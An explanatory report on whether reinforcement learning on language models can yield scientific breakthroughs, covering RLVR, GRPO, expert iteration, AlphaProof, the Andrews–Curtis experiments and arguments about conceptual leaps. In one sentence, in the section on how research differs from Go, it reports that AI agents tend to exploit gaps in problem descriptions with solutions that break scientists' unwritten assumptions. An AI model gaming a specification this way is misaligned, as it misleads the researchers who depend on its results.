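# Can reinforcement learning produce scientific breakthroughs? Trained intuition, conceptual leaps and the forecasts that depend on them

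## What is being forecast, and how reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies now use RL to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers another program can check.

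The people who build and study these models disagree about whether such training will lead to scientific breakthroughs, and how soon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was 90 percent confident that AI systems would do research at the level of Nobel laureates within ten years, according to the essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Amnon Shashua, the computer scientist who founded Mobileye, said later that year in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that the decisive moment for chemistry, physics and biology is "still well in the future".

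As stated, the two forecasts are compatible. Shashua declined to give a date and said the obstacle might be overcome in two months or might take years, and much of that range falls within Amodei's ten years. There is more disagreement over the reasons. In his 2026 essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers, describes the optimists' argument that AI should do extremely well at science because science is checkable and AI does extremely well wherever a check comes quickly. He replies that a scientific theory can take decades or centuries to check. Both the argument and his reply depend on what kind of scientific advance is meant.

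### Four grades of breakthrough

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hopes AI will identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, as EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports. People would call both a drug candidate and a theory like relativity breakthroughs, but evidence that AI can produce one is only weak evidence that it can produce the other. This report therefore sorts breakthroughs into four grades, which later sections refer to by name.

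- A known-method solution answers a question that others have already posed, with tools already to hand. Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated the planet's mass and orbit from Newton's mechanics, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted.
- A new-method solution also answers a posed question, but someone has to invent the way in. What paths do the planets follow? Johannes Kepler compared sightings of Mars made one Martian year apart, when Mars was back at the same point and only the Earth had moved. That let him plot the Earth's own orbit, and from there the orbit of Mars. The blog post *Terrence Tao talks with Dwarkesh Patel about Kepler discovering his 3 laws* (2026) calls Kepler's route to his laws "ingenious and surprising".
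- A new question is fruitful before anyone can answer it. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis about the prime numbers, which he formulated in 1859, occupied mathematicians for generations.
- A conceptual leap introduces a concept, principle or framework that changes which questions scientists ask. Einstein's idea that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime is the usual example, and Darwin's natural selection is another.

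Nobody can reliably tell in advance which grade a puzzle calls for. Patel's essay compares the discovery of Neptune with the case of Mercury, whose orbit turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian mechanics implied. An unseen planet had explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, so astronomers looked for another, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. General relativity, a new theory of gravity, accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. The Uranus anomaly had looked much the same, but explaining it had taken only a long calculation.

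The borders are not sharp either. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, but also noted that it drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. On the scale above, the refutation is a new-method solution, because its new concepts served to answer Erdős's question and did not replace it with different ones.

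### The RAND criterion

In June 2025, before any of the AI proofs that made news in 2026, the American research institute RAND published *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a commentary on what would count as convincing evidence. It accepted that AI had already made huge breakthroughs in applied science, and its main example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. But it classed these results as computational, because the programs had made progress on very hard, well-understood problems and a doubter could still describe them as souped-up supercomputers. It said that a new conceptual idea, one that a person could grasp once it was explained in words and then build on, would be "much more conclusive". Its model case was August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring, and the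 author had found no example of a language model doing anything like it.

"Much more conclusive" is weaker than "decisive", and the commentary did not expect a decisive case soon. It said that correct new results are fairly easy to produce but interesting ones are hard, and that what researchers find interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. It therefore predicted several years in which experts would disagree about whether AI output was groundbreaking or obvious, and nobody could say afterwards how much credit belonged to the model.

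The criterion requires human understanding, so a proof can be correct and still fail it. This mattered more in 2026 than when RAND published the criterion. Shashua describes one AI proof from 2026 as a file of 17 million lines of code that no person can read. Such a file may settle a question without helping anyone understand the answer.

The prediction of ambiguity has held up so far. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposed new approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive use of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. If it is right, it might qualify as a conceptual leap. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Altman praised the effort, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory is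 confirmed, it would still be unclear how much of it came from Chandrasekaran.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Dickson (2025), in *What comes for LLMs after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)?*, gives the translation into the vocabulary of RL. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward depends on whether the finished text achieves the goal. The rule that gives each action its probability is the policy, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For a problem $x$ and an attempt $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the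 probability of the whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The same product gives a probability to any longer stretch of text, such as the first step of a proof or the suggestion to try induction. A policy over tokens therefore also ranks approaches to a problem before anyone has checked any of them. This ranking is what the optimists call a trained model's intuition.

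Most of the ranking comes from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has absorbed textbooks, papers and worked solutions, and it already gives some probability to sensible steps. According to Dickson, the base model holds the core knowledge that the tasks require, and RL helps it focus on finding the solution faster. One thing optimists and sceptics disagree about is whether RL does more than this.

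A base model's test scores can be a poor predictor of how much RL will improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two snapshots of OLMo, a small open language model, saved at different points in its text training. Both answered 3.5 percent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems correctly. After the same RL, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

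In another experiment, they gave rewards by coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right, yet one snapshot went from 13.5 to 80 percent in its best run. The average gain over the 16 runs was only 4.5 percentage points, and these experiments all used small models and simple arithmetic. Still, the result means that a higher score after RL is not enough to show that the rewards taught the model anything about the subject.

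### One round of training

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can assign the reward by checking the result. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives this definition and extends it to other deterministic checkers, such as tests that code must pass.

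Suppose a model attempts a simple arithmetic problem four times. A box holds 12 pencils. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she have left? The reference answer is 29. The model's attempts differ because it draws each token at random from its probabilities.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 − 7 = 29 | 29 | 1 | +1 |
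| B | 12 + 3 = 15, then 15 − 7 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 10 × 3 = 30, 2 × 3 = 6, 30 + 6 = 36, then 36 − 7 = 29 | 29 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 + 7 = 43 | 43 | 0 | −1 |

The last column comes from a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

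where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Here both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ equal one half, so the correct attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. As *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains, the method encourages attempts that beat the group average and suppresses the rest. (If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the average and the round would have changed nothing.)

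The training procedure then adjusts $\theta$ so that every token in A and C becomes a little more probable in its place, and every token in B and D a little less. This is crude, because the reward covers the attempt as a whole. Attempt D began correctly and went wrong only when it added the 7, yet its good first step loses probability along with its bad second one. The method still works because such errors tend to average out across attempts. The advantages of the three attempts that opened by multiplying sum to +1, while the one that opened by adding has −1, so the net effect is to make multiplying first more probable.

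Suppose these were the only two openings and the model had a 75 percent chance of choosing multiplication. One update of size 1 on the model's raw scores for the two openings, averaged over the four attempts, multiplies the odds of multiplication by $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65, which raises its probability to roughly 83 percent. Real updates are far smaller. They also include a restraint, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) says keeps the model from moving too far from the language it learned in earlier training. The model improves by repeating the round over a great many problems, until it ranks steps that tend to lead to right answers more highly, including on problems it has not seen before.

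Reinforcement learning has difficulty with long tasks because a single score at the end gives very little information about any one step. Scientific American describes a mathematical search by Sergei Gukov's team that resembles a maze in which two points may be close together, but the only path between them is thousands of miles long, and nothing along the way shows whether a step was a good one.

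Another weakness of rewarding the final answer is that an attempt with two errors that happen to cancel gets the full point. Mathematicians can check work more strictly with Lean, a programming language in which they can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Lean needs no stored answer, so unsolved problems can also serve as training tasks. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* gives this as a reason for the companies' interest in open mathematical questions, since ordinary tests have become too easy for their models and a formal proof of an unsolved problem may be the hardest task that can be checked. Models have improved a great deal. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years earlier OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55 percent on problems much like Ana's pencils, while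 children aged nine to twelve scored 60.

Most of science has no such grader. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a check costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A training run that needs a great many scored attempts is therefore easy to arrange in mathematics or program search but very hard to arrange in biomedicine.

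### Search at the time of use

After training, the model's numbers stay fixed, but its users can still spend more computing on a problem. The model can run code, consult the literature, or write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Many copies can also work on the same problem, trying different approaches and reading one another's results. Search here means generating many attempts or lines of attack and keeping those that score well with a grader or by the model's own estimate.

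Search can make a rare success likely. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one success. But something has to distinguish the successful attempts from the failures. Lean can do this for a proof, whereas a successful theory of ageing may go unrecognised. Training also affects how much search is needed, because the policy determines how likely the model is to try the right idea. A model that gives that idea one chance in a thousand needs far less search than one that gives it one chance in a billion.

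The effort behind recent results varies widely. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to one of the most famous open problems. Shashua attributes the success in mathematics to the ability to search at this scale and then check the result with certainty. He says a model can pursue millions of directions for a week because a complete check is available at the end, and that it stays conservative where no check exists.

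### What counts as current methods

"Current methods" below means training a model on text, then using reinforcement learning on graded tasks, then having it reason at length, use tools and work as many cooperating copies when it is used. This includes a language model that chooses experiments for a robotic laboratory to carry out, since the laboratory is a tool. It probably also includes the approach of Shashua's company doubleAI, which he contrasts with the largest AI companies' reliance on reinforcement learning. He describes it as generating many hypotheses and examining each one thoroughly, which amounts to a heavier use of search.

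AlphaFold is outside this scope because it is a specialised model of proteins and does not work with a general language model. Models trained to simulate the physical world are also excluded. They are trained to predict how a scene or physical system will develop, rather than the next piece of text, and their supporters hope that this will give them an understanding of cause and effect that text alone does not. Mullainathan's proposal, which Zhang summarises, is excluded too. It describes a model that would combine existing human knowledge, data from the real world and the ways of operating on mathematical objects. Researchers would judge the model by the simplicity and scope of its theories as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

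The boundary between current methods and new designs affects how the forecasts should be judged. If a simulator of the physical world made a conceptual leap in 2030, that would not refute a sceptic's claim that current methods cannot make one. An optimist who expects the leap to come from such a new design agrees with the sceptic on this point.

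## The case that graded practice can train mathematical intuition

The optimists' argument begins with human expertise. A strong chess player looks at a position and seriously considers only a few of the moves that the rules allow. A mathematician who meets a new problem has a similar feeling for which techniques are worth trying. The optimists think that training with a grader can give a machine this ability too, and that a machine with enough of it will make discoveries. Their argument has five premises:

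1. An expert's intuition is a learned ranking of the available moves, made before checking any of them.
2. A grader supplies unlimited practice, because it can score as many attempts as the computers can produce.
3. Training turns the results of slow search into fast judgement. Once a system has found a good move by examining thousands of continuations, training can adjust its ranking so that it favours that move at once.
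4. Better judgement makes deeper search affordable, because the system spends less effort on bad moves.
5. The cycle repeats. Deeper search finds better moves, and these become the material for the next round of training.

No part of this cycle needs a human teacher, so there is no obvious reason for improvement to stop at human level. Extending the argument to scientific discovery requires one more assumption, that research resembles the tasks the system practised on.

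### AlphaZero and expert iteration

The cycle comes from programs that play board games. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, yet it won one game with a 37th move that no human would have played, according to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). Move 37 became the standard example of a machine going beyond the human data it learned from.

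AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network makes two estimates for each position. The policy estimate gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimate predicts who will win. The program chooses a move by tree search. It follows a promising line of play to a position it has not yet examined, then uses the network's value estimate there to revise the score of every move along the line. After many repetitions, the search usually finds a better move than the policy estimate alone would.

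The program plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then shifts the policy estimate towards the moves the search favoured, and the value estimate towards the results of the games. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed essentially the same method, which they call expert iteration, and describe it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The slow search is the expert and the fast network is its apprentice. They compare the network to human intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning. Their experiments were small enough to test several of the premises separately.

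They used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. The expert ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The apprentice learned to reproduce how the expert had divided those simulations among the possible moves, which carries more information than the chosen move alone. After further training, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the expert without looking ahead. So at least in Hex, the apprentice learned from the expert's slow search to judge moves quickly.

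Next they let the apprentice guide the search. At each position $s$, the guided search picks the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $r(s,a)$ is their total reward, and $n(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The first term is the move's average reward so far, and the second is a bonus for moves that the search has tried less often. The third term adds the apprentice's judgement, where $\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$ is the probability the apprentice gives the move and $w$ is a weight, which they set to 100.

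Suppose the apprentice gives one move a probability of 50 percent and another 1 percent. After nine simulations of each, the third term is 5 for the favoured move and 0.1 for the other, a gap that outweighs any difference in their results. After 999 simulations of each, the terms are 0.05 and 0.001, so the results determine which move the search tries next. The apprentice's intuition therefore guides the search early on, but has less influence as simulations accumulate.

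The guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain search. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, so a fairer comparison gives the plain search twice as many simulations. With that doubling, the plain search won only 56 percent of games against its original version. Play also kept improving as the cycle repeated, with later apprentices comfortably beating experts from earlier in training.

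These results support the argument about language models only by analogy. GRPO, the training method described earlier, has no tree search and scores each attempt only as a whole. In expert iteration, the search supplies a separate target for every position, which gives much more information about individual steps.

### Why small gains in judgement matter

Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps, and only one of 30 options is right at each step. If a policy picks the right option with probability $p$ at each step, an attempt succeeds with probability $p^{20}$, so finding the proof takes $1/p^{20}$ attempts on average.

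| Chance of the right step | Average attempts, 20 steps | Average attempts, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (random choice) | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
| 0.8 | about 87 | about 7,500 |

A policy that chooses correctly four times out of five needs fewer than a hundred attempts to solve a problem that random choice would never solve. This is the optimists' best reason to think that better judgement could suddenly make hard problems solvable.

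The calculation assumes that only one route leads to the proof, though real theorems often have several, which makes them easier to prove. It also assumes that the system starts over after every failure and that nothing reveals a wrong step until the end. If the system learned of each wrong step immediately, even choosing at random would take only about 310 trials, or 15.5 for each of the 20 steps. A value estimate is meant to provide some of that benefit. Lean provides only part of it, because it rejects an invalid step immediately but accepts a valid step that doesn't lead to a proof.

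The assumption most favourable to the optimists is that the policy is equally good at every step. Suppose instead that 19 of the steps are routine and the policy gets each right with probability 0.8, but the remaining step is so unusual that the policy chooses correctly with probability one in a million. The average number of attempts is then about 69 million. A sceptic could say that great discoveries follow this pattern, and that practice on ordinary problems improves only the 19 routine steps. An optimist could answer that 69 million attempts may be feasible, and that good judgement on the routine steps makes them so, because choosing at random on those steps would raise the average to about 10³⁴.

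### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (July 2024) announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A position is now the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the shortest proof scores highest. The value estimate is in effect a guess at how many steps remain.

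A program can learn Go by playing itself from an empty board, but AlphaProof needed statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean to train on. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Even a faulty translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

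The training program favoured practice on new statements and on those that AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts. It gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never solved. AlphaProof then learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, and the program discarded failed attempts.

By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This is good evidence, from outside board games, that training can turn the results of search into judgement.

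AlphaProof's general training was not enough for the hardest problems, so it trained again on each one. A language model wrote variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. A person stuck on a problem might also try a special case first. The language model then wrote more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there were hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof ran its whole training cycle on these variants and the target together.

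The table gives the share of problems solved in two test sets, one of past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and the other of problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. A chip-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
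| Practice on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice on variants solved many problems that search had not, but it used at least a hundred times as much computing as the longer search. The table therefore doesn't show which method would do better with equal computing.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Solving each problem took two or three days of practice on variants of it. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a separate language model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. A year later, systems that worked in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard.

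AlphaProof failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past Olympiad problems, after practising on variants, it solved 75.7 percent of those in number theory but only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics. Poorer practice material may be part of the reason. In a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translation system correctly translated 81 percent of the algebra problems on its first attempt, but only 33 percent of the combinatorics problems. If that is the explanation, judgement improves where there are good practice problems, and the improvement may not extend far beyond them, even within school mathematics.

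### The Andrews–Curtis puzzles

Sergei Gukov's team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tried reinforcement learning on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a problem from 1965 that, unlike contest problems, nobody is known to have solved.

The conjecture concerns a puzzle that starts with two words made of the letters $x$ and $y$ and their inverses. A letter next to its inverse cancels out. The player may invert a word, multiply one word by the other, or put a letter in front of a word and the letter's inverse behind it. The goal is to reach the single letters $x$ and $y$. From $xy$ and $y$, this takes three moves: invert $y$, multiply $xy$ by the result to leave $x$, and invert the second word back to $y$. Andrews and Curtis conjectured that a solution exists whenever setting both starting words equal to 1 forces $x$ and $y$ to equal 1.

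A computer can easily check a solution, but finding one may be very hard. Each turn allows 12 possible moves, so there are about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of 20 moves. Mathematicians have proved that some starting words need astronomically long solutions. Caltech's account of the project describes research problems that take a million or more steps, but the longest solution the team's reinforcement learning found had 1,085 moves.

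Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, trained their program on 1,190 puzzles from a family that mathematicians had proposed as possible counterexamples. The program gained 1,000 points for solving a puzzle and lost 10 points for each step that didn't solve it, or fewer if the puzzle's two words had fewer than 10 letters in total. Over most of a long route, the penalty was therefore the same whether or not the program was getting closer to a solution.

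Training went from easy to hard. The program first worked through the puzzles in order of size, and the researchers raised the limit on solution length from 200 moves to 400, then 800, then 1,200. In earlier runs with fixed limits, the best program solved 431 puzzles with a limit of 200 moves but only 219 with a limit of 2,000, though the 2,000-move run was still improving when it ended.

Greedy search, a much simpler program that involves no learning, did better. It always continues from the shortest pair of words it has found so far. It solved 533 of the 1,190 puzzles, including all 431 that the program with the 200-move limit had solved. But the program trained with rising limits solved two puzzles that greedy search had missed. Its solutions took 205 and 1,085 moves, or 195 and 381 once the researchers removed moves that had no effect. In both cases the words had to grow to about 30 letters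 before they could shrink, a kind of detour that greedy search tends to avoid.

The team also proved that every puzzle in three infinite subfamilies has a solution, and they found shorter forms of most of the Akbulut–Kirby puzzles, another well-known set of possible counterexamples. Reinforcement learning contributed little to these results. Greedy search solved every test puzzle of one type, which encouraged the researchers to look for a proof covering the whole type, and they wrote it themselves. The shorter forms also began with a greedy search. Caltech's account emphasises "super moves", which combine several moves into one, but Shehper and colleagues call the improvement from them "rather modest".

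The conjecture remains open, and so does its most famous test case, a 13-letter Akbulut–Kirby puzzle called AK(3). *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited* (2025) credits the team with solving AK(3) under looser rules in August 2024. Shehper and colleagues later found that a misprint in an older paper undermines this result.

Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), from the same group, investigated in *The Two-Hump Problem* why the puzzles are so hard to learn from. They first redefined the moves so that one new move can replace many old ones. Greedy search could then solve the original 533 puzzles by examining at most 614 positions for each, instead of up to a million. It solved 604 puzzles with a limit of 10,000 positions and 640 with a limit of 1 million, but no more with a limit of 10 million, so nearly all the puzzles were either easy for the search or beyond its reach.

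The computer can check any number of Andrews–Curtis solutions, but a learner needs puzzles slightly harder than those it can already solve, and there are very few of these. This is a problem for the premise that a grader supplies unlimited practice. Scrambling a solved puzzle, as one would scramble a Rubik's cube, produced only easy ones. Scrambling AK(3) produced puzzles that the programs turned back into AK(3). Fagan and colleagues constructed some puzzles of intermediate difficulty by other means, and these raised the most puzzles solved by reinforcement learning from 591 to 610. The previous program had solved 457.

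Even so, reinforcement learning never solved a puzzle that the new greedy search had not. Fagan and colleagues also tried using the trained policy to guide a search, which had worked so well in Hex. In a preliminary test, this guided search solved the same 610 puzzles as the policy alone, with solutions about 10 percent shorter. AlphaZero's method had done worse on these puzzles than the simpler form of reinforcement learning that the team adopted. The team still expects further progress to require learning, partly because the trained program found much shorter solutions than greedy search, especially to the harder puzzles.

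The study gives optimists reason for caution but does not refute them. The programs were small, used no large language model and learned only from these puzzles. Fagan and McCammond (2026), in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples*, also describe the conjecture as "wide open, likely to be false". If it is false, some puzzles have no solution, and failing to solve those does not show poor judgement.

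### What the optimists claim

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, makes a broad version of the argument in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). He holds that many of the hardest scientific problems are "at their core, search and reasoning problems", and he describes machine intuition as a learned strategy for finding a way through immense complexity. He predicts that within five years AI will have enabled dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs.

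Kohli says "enabled" and also calls AI a tool in the hands of scientists, so his prediction could come true without any AI system making a conceptual leap. Two of his main examples, AlphaFold and GNoME (a model that predicts which new materials will be stable), learned mainly from scientific data that people had already collected. They show that machines can acquire useful scientific judgement, but not that reinforcement learning is the way to acquire it.

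David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-authors on the AlphaProof paper conclude that "learning at scale from grounded experience" produces complex mathematical reasoning. By grounded experience they mean attempts that receive feedback from a reliable checker such as Lean. They argue that a system that learns from its own verified attempts can move far beyond imitating human proofs.

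Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies open-ended learning, accepts part of this argument. In a 2026 talk reported by Air Street Press, she proposed treating discovery as a reinforcement learning problem, because a reward leaves the system free to find solutions that no person would think of. But she thinks discovery needs more than reinforcement learning. She would add a search for new and varied ideas, whether or not they score well at first, and training across many research tasks so that a system gets better at discovery in general.

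Her team has built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million small AI research tasks. Early results suggest that practice on more numerous and varied tasks improves a system's performance on tasks it has not seen. This is encouraging for optimists because it bears on whether judgement transfers. However, the tasks all come from AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and measure the result.

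### Where research differs from Go

The weakest point in the argument is the comparison with games. The rules of Go never change, and every finished game has a winner. Move 37 was surprising, but the goal was still to win the game. Researchers often have to work out what would count as progress, and they sometimes have to invent the concepts they need to make it.

The optimists can reply that mathematics already differs from Go in some of these ways, and the method still worked. AlphaProof had no single starting position, so its designers gave it 80 million different ones. Its moves are lines of text instead of choices from a short list, and it can introduce intermediate claims. The scoring even encourages such claims. When a proof splits into several parts, only the longest part counts, so AlphaProof scores best when an intermediate claim divides the work evenly. A new concept could earn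 a reward in a similar way if it shortened the proof for an existing question.

This reply is convincing for solutions that use known methods and plausible for those that need new ones. Hubert and colleagues don't extend it to everything mathematicians do. They write that contest problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research also requires "theory building", or adding new concepts to the library. They regard mathematical taste as an open question too. The Andrews–Curtis work is a small example of the difficulty. The large gain in efficiency came when researchers redefined the moves, a change that no program had proposed.

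Another reply is that people can keep choosing the goals. Kohli expects scientists to design the questions while machines do more of the solving. He admits that this is already difficult, because AI agents tend to exploit any gap in a problem's description by finding solutions that break the scientists' unwritten assumptions. Even if scientists learn to write better descriptions, this division of labour leaves new questions, and probably most conceptual leaps, to people.

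Raileanu's reply is the most ambitious, because she wants machines to help choose the goals. She points out that an early computer needed the vacuum tube, which engineers had invented to amplify radio signals. A grader looking for progress towards a computer would have given the vacuum tube no credit at the time. She proposes keeping a varied population of ideas and rewarding novelty and interest as well as performance, so that an idea with no present use survives until something else makes it useful. Novelty and interest are hard to measure, so for now she would have a language model judge what a person would find interesting.

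## The case that conceptual leaps are out of reach of current methods

Raileanu's vacuum tube is one example of a wider problem. A grader can reward only the merit it can detect at the time, and some of the most important ideas in science looked poor when they were new. Patel's case against the optimists is based on this problem. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, thinks language models can't come up with such ideas at all, however good the grader is.

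Different evidence would answer Patel and Zahavy. A reward that identified good theories early would answer Patel's argument, but it would be useless if models never proposed a good theory. One clear case of a language model making a conceptual leap would refute Zahavy's, but Patel could still say that nobody knows how to train for such leaps.

Both arguments predate the results of autumn 2026. Zahavy dated his paper 27 January, and Patel's essay was online by 21 July. OpenAI announced its solution to a famous problem about fluid motion on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That proof doesn't directly contradict either argument. Patel is concerned with theories that take decades to check, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Zahavy had already accepted that AI was rapidly mastering proof.

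### Theories that a grader would have marked down

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a model in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Ptolemy's established model had the Earth at the centre. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel says that Copernicus's model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's and was no simpler. Planets move in ellipses at varying speeds, which Ptolemy had approximated with the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks uniform. Copernicus rejected the equant on philosophical grounds, so he had to add extra small circles, called epicycles, to compensate.

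A training run in 1543 that rewarded theories for accuracy and penalised them for complexity would have favoured Ptolemy's model over Copernicus's on both counts. Even if the two models had been equally accurate, the reward would not have indicated that Copernicus's would lead to Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity.

Copernicus's model did have some advantages. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which follows naturally if the Earth is moving too, while Ptolemy had needed a special addition to explain it. The model also implied that Venus should go through a full set of phases, like the Moon, and Galileo observed them in 1610. A grader that rewarded successful new predictions would have marked down Ptolemy's model at that point, 67 years after Copernicus published his. But it still couldn't have singled out Copernicus's model, because Tycho Brahe had since proposed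 one that implied the same phases and backward motion, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

Stellar parallax could distinguish a Sun-centred system from an Earth-centred one. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, and his critics objected that nobody saw such a shift. Friedrich Bessel first measured one in 1838. For about two thousand years, a reward based on this test would have favoured a stationary Earth because instruments were too weak to detect the shift.

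By 1838, when stellar parallax was first measured, astronomers had already accepted that the Earth moves. Patel acknowledges this and attributes it to a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb, which he says nobody understands well enough to describe, let alone turn into a reward for training a model.

His comparison of Neptune with Vulcan raises a different question: how long a grader should keep rewarding work on a theory after its predictions fail. After the success with Neptune, a reward based on what had worked before would have favoured another hidden planet as the explanation of Mercury's orbit. When nobody found Vulcan, a supporter of Newton could have said that it was too small to see, then that dust was hiding it, then that a magnetic field was disturbing the instruments. Each idea was worth investigating, and a discovery at any stage would have been a triumph for Newton's theory.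 A grader that rejected theories at the first failed prediction would have rejected Newton's over the orbit of Uranus, just before it led to the discovery of Neptune, but one that tolerated more failures would have gone on rewarding the search for Vulcan.

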